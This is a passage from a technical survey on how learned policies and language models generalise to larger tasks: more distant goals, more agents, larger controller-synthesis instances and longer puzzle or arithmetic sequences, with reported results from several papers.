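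The trained networks' behavior fit this explanation. Networks trained on more distant goals chose actions that depended less on the goal and more on the current state, even when the goal was close. Adding unrelated goals to the training data, which also makes goals less informative, made every algorithm perform worse.

To counter the effect, Zhou and colleagues first train a teacher policy only on nearby goals. They then give a student policy distant goals and train it to copy the teacher's actions towards an intermediate waypoint. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) describes this kind of copying as an implicit way to enforce planning invariance. Zhou and colleagues also require small changes in the current state to affect the student's action in the same way as the teacher's.

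The added requirement raised success from 4% to 30% on tasks with three cubes and from 73% to 87% for the ant in a giant maze, compared with copying actions alone. Part of the ant's gain came from the teacher's smaller network, since success was 80% when teacher and student had the same design. With four cubes, success reached only 3%. Training took 1.6 to 3.8 times as long.

### Choosing training distances

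If a planner will supply waypoints at run time, the policy should train mainly on goals about as far away as those waypoints. A policy that has to accept distant goals directly also needs some distant goals in training, or the inputs will be unfamiliar.

Near goals should remain common in either case. In some of Zhou and colleagues' tests, policies still did well when most training goals were near and a few were far. No single mixture suited every algorithm, so a developer has to compare several. The comparison should measure success on near goals separately, because a decline there might not show in an average over all distances.

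These results seem to conflict with those of Tong and colleagues, who found that adding a few slightly longer paths helped a great deal. The data may explain the difference. Their examples were all shortest paths, so the first move was always a correct one for the goal. A recording of an ordinary run may contain detours and mistakes, and the farther away its final state is, the harder it is to infer from that state whether the first action was good.

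### Giving the policy waypoints at run time

A developer can also leave the trained policy unchanged and give it nearer goals. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) do this with a sample of states from the training recordings. They use the policy's value estimates to calculate distances between these states, then search for the shortest path to the goal. During the run, the program gives the policy the farthest point on this path that appears within reach.

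Errors in the distances can make two places on opposite sides of a wall look close together, so Opryshko and colleagues add a steep penalty to long hops in the search. The path then uses a long hop only if there is no chain of short ones. In support of this choice, they found that violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps among groups of three states that were all close together, compared with more than 570 among all groups of three.

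The table shows success rates for HIQL in giant mazes, with and without these waypoints.

| Robot | Recordings | HIQL alone | With waypoints from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Short | 0% | 81% |
| Ant | Short | 1% | 79% |
| Humanoid | Short | 4% | 78% |
| Ant | Long | 65% | 66% |

HIQL already chooses its own waypoints with a learned network. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* points out that such policies have a form of planning invariance by construction, but that doesn't help if they choose bad waypoints. With short recordings, HIQL apparently failed mainly because it chose bad waypoints, since the same policy could follow a better path.

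Opryshko and colleagues expect the search to help most when a task requires joining several short trips, the policy is reliable on each one, and the recordings include the states in between. The search did not help on their robot-arm tasks, which did not meet these conditions because the test goals lay outside the recorded states.

The distance between waypoints is a compromise. Close waypoints are easier to reach but can make the route less direct, while distant ones may require the policy to find its own way around obstacles. Errors can also add up when a route has many waypoints.

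Running the same long trips with and without waypoints also helps to locate a fault. If good waypoints raise success a lot, the policy can make the short trips but doesn't act consistently towards distant goals. The developer can then keep the waypoints or train the policy to copy its own short-trip actions when it is given a distant goal. If good waypoints don't help, the developer should next test short trips in each part of the world, starting with places that every long route must pass through.

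## Adding more agents or components

A distant goal makes one agent's task longer. Extra agents change the task for everyone, because each agent can get in the others' way.

*Multi-agent path finding* is the problem of moving many agents to their goals on a grid without collisions. At each time step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and two agents may not enter the same cell or swap places. In the *lifelong* version, an agent receives a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. The usual measure is then *throughput*, the total number of goals the agents complete per time step.

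A policy can choose each agent's move from what is nearby, so it doesn't have to compare all the joint moves. An agent that sees 11 by 11 cells gets an input of the same size whether there are 100 agents or 10,000. If the map grows along with the number of agents, the input also contains about as many neighbours as before. Similarly, a graph network gets familiar inputs when node degree stays the same.

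### Number and density

The table compares four cases, one of which has 140 agents moving on a square map with 700 free cells and no obstacles. The fourth column gives the expected number of other agents in the 5 by 5 cells around an agent. The last column gives the number of agents divided by the average trip length, which is the throughput if goals are random and no agent ever blocks another.

| Agents | Free cells | Occupied | Others nearby | Average trip | Goals per step without blocking |
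|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 700 | 20% | 4.8 | 18 steps | 7.9 |
| 140 | 7,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 56 steps | 2.5 |
| 1,400 | 7,000 | 20% | 4.8 | 56 steps | 25 |
| 280 | 700 | 40% | 9.6 | 18 steps | 16 |

Increasing both the number of agents and the map's area tenfold leaves each agent's surroundings looking the same. Doubling the number of agents on the small map changes those surroundings much more. Trips are longer on the larger map, so ten times as many agents can complete only about 3.2 times as many goals in the same time. A developer who expected a tenfold increase in throughput would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

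A larger map also allows longer chains of blocking, in which one agent waits for a second, which waits for a third. An agent at the back of a long chain can't see the cause of the delay, even if its immediate surroundings look familiar.

### From 140 agents to 10,000

Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, trained policies on small maps and tested them with up to 20,000 agents. At each time step, the policy works as follows:

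1. A convolutional network reads the whole map, including all positions and goals, and gives every cell a score for waiting and for each direction. It runs once for all agents, so its cost depends on the area of the map.
2. For each agent, the program starts from probabilities that favour short routes to the goal. It adjusts them using the scores along possible routes over the next four steps.
3. An allocation procedure lowers the probability of moving to a cell that several agents want. It alternates between making each agent's probabilities sum to one and limiting each cell to one expected agent.
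4. Each agent takes its most probable move. If moves conflict, the simulator cancels some of them, and those agents wait.

Choe trained one policy for warehouse-like layouts and one for irregular maps, without demonstrations from a planner. The reward was the total number of goals completed by all agents. The policy for irregular maps was trained with at most 140 agents, on maps no larger than 32 by 32 cells.

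The table compares these policies with the best of nine other methods on each of six large layouts with 10,000 agents. WPPL and LLLG are planners, and SILLM-DG is a learned policy that follows planned guide paths.

| Layout | Goals per step | Time per step | Best other method | Goals per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.3 | 8 ms | WPPL | 42.8 | 1,809 ms |
| Sortation centre | 44.2 | 8 ms | WPPL | 44.3 | 1,315 ms |
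| Berlin streets | 33.0 | 9 ms | SILLM-DG | 30.0 | 300 ms |
| Paris streets | 33.2 | 9 ms | SILLM-DG | 30.9 | 311 ms |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.2 | 6 ms | LLLG | 54.8 | 1,869 ms |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 47.5 | 7 ms | LLLG | 45.9 | 1,883 ms |

The policies matched or beat the best alternative to within about 1%, and were far faster. The speed comparison favours them somewhat because they ran on a GPU and the two planners did not. On the first two layouts, another learned method came within 1% of their throughput while taking 13 ms per step.

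In these tests, agents occupied 17% to 26% of the free cells. The irregular-map policy was trained at densities of 17% to 34%, so its tests used about seventy times as many agents as training did, but at densities within the training range. This is strong evidence that the policy generalises to more agents, but not that it generalises to denser traffic.

Average throughput also doesn't always show that some agents are stuck. Choe compared the number of goals each agent completed with the number it could have completed alone on the map. Agents averaged 94% or more of that number on three layouts, but only 62% in Berlin and 65% in Paris. In Berlin, about 60 of the 10,000 agents completed no goal in 2,500 steps. The congestion was more visible in longer runs, and throughput in Paris averaged only 23.4 over 10,000 steps.

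Adding agents can by itself break a policy if one of the policy's inputs depends on the number of agents. RAILGUN, an earlier convolutional policy, labels agents by index and describes goals by their unscaled distance. When Choe ran it with 10,000 agents, it completed at most 0.01 goals per step. Rescaling those two inputs to their training range raised the rate to between 1.2 and 5.6, which is still poor, so unfamiliar inputs were only part of the problem.

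### The sudden decline at 20,000 agents

On the random map with 20% obstacles, throughput rose to 54.5 goals per step with 12,000 agents, and the policy was still ahead of the other methods with 16,000. With 20,000 agents, throughput fell to 32.6, lower than with 10,000 agents, even with a faster version of the allocation procedure.

Choe suggests that this happens because the allocation procedure runs out of iterations. Two agents that want the same cell are linked, since a change in one agent's probabilities affects the other's. If the second agent also competes with a third for another cell, all three are linked. Settling who goes where takes many iterations in a large group, and stopping early leaves agents with incompatible moves, which the simulator cancels.

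Measurements of the largest linked group support this explanation.

| Setting | Free cells occupied | Average size of largest group | Allocation iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on irregular maps | 17–34% | 4 agents | 48 used |
| 16,000 agents | 31% | 33 agents | 288 needed |
| 20,000 agents | 38% | 3,641 agents | 4,608 needed |

Adding 25% more agents made the largest group about 110 times as large. A simple model shows how such a jump can occur. If each agent in a group brings in m further agents on average, the expected size of the group is

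1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

for m below one. This is 2 agents for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. Once m reaches one, only the size of the map and the number of agents limit the group. A small increase in density can therefore turn many local conflicts into one that extends across the map.

Density is probably not the whole cause. On a 64 by 64 map, the policy still outperformed the other methods when 2,000 agents occupied 62% of the free cells, but on the 256 by 256 map it had fallen behind when agents occupied 38% of them. The larger map has room for larger groups, but its runs also lasted 2,500 steps instead of 1,000, so congestion had more time to build up.

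Choe improved the results without retraining. Running 4,608 iterations instead of 288 raised throughput at 20,000 agents from 32.6 to 42.0, which supports the explanation about iterations. Letting agents with cancelled moves choose again among unclaimed cells raised it further, to 54.1. This further gain points to another cause that Choe also describes. Agents choose their moves independently, so conflicts remain even after a good allocation.

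The full repair increased the time per step from 23 to about 300 ms, and throughput ranged from 40.0 to 67.5 across three training runs. A faster setting with 864 iterations took 61 ms per step and reached a throughput of 48.0, about the same as SILLM-DG, which took 465 ms. The repair was not enough at still higher densities. With 1,000 agents in a small 33-by-57-cell warehouse, the policy completed 3.9 goals per step, compared with 5.6 for a simple planner with learned travel costs.

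### Messages between neighbouring agents

Agents can also coordinate by exchanging messages. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate a central planner. Each agent sees the 11 by 11 cells around it and combines up to 13 messages, including its own. The limit is 13 because only agents in the 12 nearest cells could collide with it in the next step. The agents exchange messages four times before they move, so they can relay information between other agents.

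Each agent has a single goal here, and a run succeeds only if all agents are on their goals at the same time. This is a strict criterion for large groups, because small risks of failure compound across agents as they do across steps. If each agent independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, all 5,000 would succeed in less than 1% of runs.

The table shows results on one warehouse map, where a collision is an attempted move that the simulator cancels.

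| Agents | Solved, two rounds of messages | Solved, four rounds | Collisions per run, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 64 | 77% | 100% | 25 |
| 96 | 9% | 100% | 79 |
| 128 | 1% | 100% | 227 |
| 192 | 0% | 94% | 1,175 |

With four rounds, the success rate hardly changed, but six times as many agents caused over 200 times as many collisions. Counting collisions would therefore have revealed the growing congestion long before any run failed. The policy had trained with four rounds, so its results with two don't show that two are too few in general. Using up to eight rounds didn't clearly improve the results.

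Vyaltsev and colleagues also tested the policy on 256-by-256-cell maps. With 20% obstacles, 5,000 agents, occupying about 10% of the free cells, reached their goals in 559 steps. With 30% obstacles, 1,000 agents succeeded, but 2,000 had not finished after 2,048 steps, although they occupied only about 4% of the free cells. Narrow passages can evidently matter more than the overall density of agents, though the published table gives only one result for each combination.

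### Warehouse robots that block each other

A *deadlock* occurs when each robot in a group is waiting for another in the group to move. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained policies with four robots in small warehouses and then added robots without enlarging the map. In a standard block layout, the better policy, trained with the PPO algorithm, kept a high success rate up to eight robots. Its success rate then declined, and it failed completely with more than 17 robots.

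With four robots, this policy solved 96% of test cases. If each robot had kept the same independent risk of failure, 16 robots would have succeeded 0.96^4, or 85%, of the time. The actual drop was much larger, so the robots' effects on one another must have grown.

The learned policy also had a limit, but two classical planners failed with fewer robots. One solved fewer than half the cases with six robots, and the other, conflict-based search, solved none with more than 13. Conflict-based search finds an optimal plan if it has enough time, so its failures probably reflect the time limit, which makes the learned policy's advantage a practical one.

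Müller's test raised number and density together, as many smaller tests do. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), a policy trained on four agents transferred well to six and eight. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), adding agents and obstacles to a map of fixed size made all the comparison methods unsafe, while the proposed method remained safe. Neither result shows how a policy would handle many more agents at the original density.

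### Training on varied numbers of agents

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recordings from several tasks at once. The tasks differed in the number of agents and in other ways, such as the layout of a simulated warehouse. Training on several tasks instead of one raised performance on unseen tasks to 3.2 times the level, on average. In the warehouse, adding more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones.

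They also prove a bound on how much reward the policy loses on a new task compared with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ ε + 2L × d

Here ε is the largest loss on any training task, and d measures how much the new task differs from the closest training task. L limits how fast any policy's reward can change as the task changes. The factor of two arises because the trained policy and the best policy can each change by up to L × d between the two tasks. More varied training tasks reduce d.

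Hidaoui and colleagues warn that the assumption behind L may fail if the task's structure changes abruptly. The jump in group size between 16,000 and 20,000 agents suggests how this could happen in traffic. Near such a jump, L would have to be very large, so the bound would guarantee little even for a density close to the training range.

### Components in controller synthesis

The same problem occurs when the interacting parts are machine or software components. *Controller synthesis* is the automatic construction of a controller that keeps a system out of unsafe states and ensures it can always complete its task. If a system has n components with k states each, it can have up to k^n combined states. That is 4 for n = k = 2 and more than 400 million billion for n = k = 15.

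A synthesis program can avoid building all these states by exploring transitions one at a time until it finds a controller or proves that none exists. Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, trained a policy to choose which transition to explore next. A bad choice wastes time but can't produce a wrong controller, because the program checks the result itself.

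The policy was trained on the smallest case, (n, k) = (2, 2), and tested on every combination up to (15, 15), which gives 225 instances per domain. Its input leaves out the components' numbers so that it can work at any size. For example, "aircraft 1 lands" and "aircraft 2 lands" both become "land".

*Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* adds a graph network that also receives the transitions explored so far. The table compares how many instances each learned policy and a hand-written exploration rule solved under the same limit.

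| Domain | Rule, 10 minutes | Original policy, 10 minutes | Rule, 5,000 transitions | Graph policy, 5,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Traffic | 88 | 99 | 57 | 65 |
| Bidding Workflow | 47 | 159 | 38 | 46 |
| Travel Agency | 65 | 99 | 45 | 60 |
| Transfer Line | 225 | 225 | 195 | 221 |
| Dining Philosophers | 137 | 89 | 97 | 52 |
| Cat and Mouse | 24 | 23 | Not tested | Out of memory |

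In Dining Philosophers, philosophers sit around a table and share a fork with each neighbour. Each needs two forks to eat, so they deadlock if everyone picks up one and waits. Delgado and colleagues think their policy is weak here and in Cat and Mouse mainly because it lacks the component numbers, which a good order of exploration depends on. The graph policy's developers instead say the philosophers are so similar that it is hard to learn which transitions matter. The hand-written rule happens to explore likely deadlocks first.

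In both domains, the original policy was already no better than the rule at the training size, so size is not the only cause of these failures. But a small training case leaves out part of the problem, because 15 philosophers can form a longer waiting circle than two can.

Both methods choose among saved copies of the network by their results on larger instances. When Delgado and colleagues chose by results on the training instance instead, the total fell from 695 solved instances to 583, about the same as the rule's 586. The total of 695 is not strictly zero-shot, because the selection used instances from the final test.

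The two measures of size also interact. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 60 policies on six small versions of Air Traffic, where n is the number of aircraft and k the number of altitude levels. The policies they examined in detail did well only in a narrow diagonal band of n and k values around their training case. The band may be diagonal partly because aircraft per level is a kind of density, and no safe controller exists when aircraft outnumber levels. A weighted average of several policies solved a wider range of sizes than any single policy.

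### Finding the cause of a failure with more agents

A developer can start from a training case and change one thing at a time. The first test enlarges the map and adds agents in proportion, so density stays the same. The second adds agents to the original map. If the policy fails only the second test, density is the likely cause. If it fails the first, the developer should check for inputs that grow with the number of agents or the width of the map, and for longer chains of agents blocking one another. A third test narrows the passages while keeping the number and density of agents fixed.

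To measure blocking, the program can record at each step which agent occupies the cell another agent is trying to enter. Following these links gives the longest chain of blocked agents, and a chain that returns to its start may be a deadlock. If the chains in the larger tests are much longer than any in training, good results on small maps are weak evidence of how the policy will handle the longer chains.

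Thirty robots in a single-file corridor form a long chain as soon as the robot at the front stops. A developer can therefore use cases like this to test for the problem without needing thousands of agents, and can add other cases like it to the training data.

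## Judging language models on longer tasks

The tests described so far relied on knowing which sizes were in the training data. People outside the company that trained a large language model usually don't know this. These models learn from enormous collections of text, which probably include worked solutions to famous puzzles and programs that solve them at any size. A model that solves a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi may have generalised from smaller towers or seen the ten-disk solution in training.

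The language models tested in *The Illusion of Thinking* did worse on an American mathematics competition from 2025 than on one from 2024. Human contestants did better on the 2025 competition, so its problems may have been easier. The paper suggests that solutions to the 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

Failures are also hard to interpret. In the same study, a model almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect that river-crossing examples are rarer on the web. They therefore compare sizes only within the same puzzle.

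Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing how many times a model can repeat an easy step correctly. They choose a step that the model nearly always gets right, fill the task with new random data so that the answer can't be in the training set, and then increase the number of repetitions. A fall in accuracy then can't be due to harder steps. The test does not establish size generalisation, because the training data may have contained tasks of the same length.

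### Four puzzles and a sudden collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025, started a public dispute about such tests. It examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, the checkers puzzle, block stacking and River Crossing. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the moves one by one. Each model had 25 attempts at each size.

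On the smallest puzzles, models without extra reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

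A constant error rate per move could explain part of the collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which take 255 moves. If it had the same error rate at every move and every size, it would solve 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. At a 3% success rate, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time.

A constant error rate does not easily explain where the first error occurs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. With a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both. The number of disks may therefore also affect the error rate, although with only 25 attempts per size, the difference could be due to chance.

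### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

A few days later, Lawsen (2025) published a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One of its objections was that the models had too little room to answer. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the main models in the study could produce at most 64,000. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks is the largest puzzle whose full solution fits within that limit.

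The Apple researchers later removed the results for more than twelve disks, but most of the models had already failed by nine. An early version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models repeat the whole list of moves as they reason. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models stop early to keep their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

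Early stopping can't explain most of the failures, because an answer that merely stops early contains no wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the study had counted failures on larger versions against the models. The revised paper omits these versions. Its conclusion about the puzzle didn't depend on them, since most models already failed with three pairs.

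Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The program needs only the puzzle's recursive rule, so it is equally short for 15 disks or 50. Writing it shows that a model can express the rule in code, but not that it can carry out the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require. The Apple researchers replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. For a developer who only needs the puzzle solved, asking for a program is the better method.

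The comment's objections are more useful than its evidence. Lawsen acknowledges that the program test had too few trials to support strong statistical conclusions, and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Other critics blamed the way models choose tokens. A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so a long answer gives it many chances to draw a bad one. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. The Apple researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 at zero, and it failed completely with eight disks and with four blocks in block stacking. With random draws, it had solved 44.1% of the four-block problems.

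Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of the collapse. The result does not rule out accumulated errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong. It is also weaker evidence than it appears, because each puzzle had only one starting position per size, and repeated attempts at temperature zero would give nearly the same answer.

### Later replications

Asking for a few moves at a time removes the need for a long answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, giving the model the resulting position after each group of moves and asking it to continue. In ten attempts per size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks upwards. Two copies taking turns did worse and often moved back and forth without making progress. The length of a single answer was evidently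 not the only problem, though the model still had to get every move right.

River Crossing gave very different results. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the model only on solvable versions, it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

This is probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine, in which one pair stays with the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three has no room for two pairs, so the solver has to find a much less obvious sequence. The larger instance is easier, even though its solution is many times longer.

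In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, play the Tower of Hanoi move by move. The models sent each move to a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so they didn't have to keep track of the disks.

The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and then repeated the same moves, although they had the full history. These results come from single runs with at most eight disks, so the exact size at which the models failed is uncertain. The looping suggests that the history may have contributed to the failures.

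### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99 that is drawn at random for each run. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total. For example, if the total is 57 and the next word's number is −64, the correct answer is −7.

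The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

Larger models stayed accurate for more steps than smaller ones, although nearly all of them could do a single step. The models could look up numbers and add two numbers almost perfectly when they did each task on its own, so neither task alone was the difficulty. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they had to both look up the numbers and keep the total.

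### Errors planted in the history

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models saw their own earlier mistakes. To separate this effect from the effect of a longer conversation, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and chose what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting only new mistakes.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

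Increasing model size largely solved the problem of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but, like smaller models, became less accurate when it contained errors.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text. The chat history also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked on each turn afresh.

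Merely asking a model to reason step by step was not enough to prevent the effect. Three other remedies had mixed results:

- **Checking earlier answers.** Asking Gemma3 models to recheck the total before each step helped at first. But the checks soon filled the space available for the conversation, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.
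- **Majority voting.** Taking the most common of several answers in each turn helped only slightly, even with as many tokens in total as a step-by-step answer would use.
- **A shorter history.** Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In a task that depends on earlier details, the model would lose information.

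The effect may also occur outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by language-model agents and looked for agents that kept building on earlier mistakes. They found this pattern in about 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in a web shop and 20% in a set of general assistant tasks. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and the failures may also have had other causes.

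### The longest sums of 2025

A model can also receive many words at once and report only the final total. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers this way without written reasoning, though some could add hundreds with it. The table shows the longest sums that four models released in 2025 completed with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce this result, calculated from the formula linking step accuracy to length.

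| Model | Numbers added | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These scores are now of historical interest. To measure a current model, a developer can repeat the test with new random numbers, which can't have been in the training data. The repeat should use more runs, since Sinha and colleagues had only 20 to 50 for each of the largest models.

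Another weakness of the test is that a model can add the numbers in groups and then combine the results, instead of adding them in order. The researchers therefore also had the models multiply chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to split into parallel parts. The results were similar. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they managed considerably longer chains with it.

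METR's measurements, discussed earlier, define a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. In 2025, the length of task that the best models completed with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Those tasks are closer to real work, but longer ones may also contain harder steps, so the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

### A model of accumulating noise

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers another simple explanation for failures on long tasks, besides a constant error rate. It proposes that attention introduces small errors that build up with length, and that the output stays correct until the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

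Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2 and the task has length c, the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The square comes from the assumption that the typical size of the error grows in proportion to length. The table compares this assumption with a constant error rate, where both give 50% accuracy at length 100.

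| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, so good results on short tasks can make a model look safer on long ones than it is.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the models had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not work. The prompt supplied a rule for finding the disk to move, which is to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves.

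Accuracy collapsed as c grew, although the number of disks stayed at ten and the models didn't have to work out a strategy. More moves are therefore enough to cause a collapse, even without more disks. The formula fitted these results well, as it did in most of the other tests. A formula that assumed independent errors for each token didn't fit these results well.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one prescribed method, the formula fitted again.

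A good fit is limited evidence for the proposed cause. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and the study did not measure the noise inside the models. A formula in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about equally well.

If the theory is right and attention drifts to the wrong digits, labelling each digit should help. The researchers therefore asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary one.

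### A million moves, one at a time

If errors are rare and independent, a system can remove them by voting on each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is relatively small and has no extended reasoning.

The system makes a separate call to the model for each vote. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model answers with the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps making calls until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning position on to the next step. No call includes the full history, so the model can't be influenced by a long record of its own mistakes.

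To see how well this works, suppose the correct answer gets each vote with probability p, and a single wrong answer gets it with probability 1 − p. If the votes are independent, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because reversing every vote in a sequence where the correct answer wins gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser, so the reversed sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. This ratio is the same for every such pair.

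With p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99. Each increase of k by one therefore makes errors about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps with 20 disks | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

The number of votes needed per step rises slowly as tasks get longer, because the lead required for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of three votes takes about 3.1 votes per step on average, and a lead of four takes about 4.1.

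The real model made an error in roughly one step in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The error rate per step hardly changed as the researchers added disks. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Before counting votes, the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers were much more likely to be wrong, and both faults tended to occur when the model had become confused. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers made this less common, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

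The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a known procedure very reliably. People chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, and an ordinary program could have produced the same moves with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version that divides problems by itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### Steps on which the votes agree on a mistake

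Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose that on one step the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The correct answer wins 23% of the time if voting stops when one answer leads by three votes, but only 1.7% of the time if the required lead is ten. More voting therefore makes the model more likely to fail at that step, and one failed step is enough to ruin the whole run.

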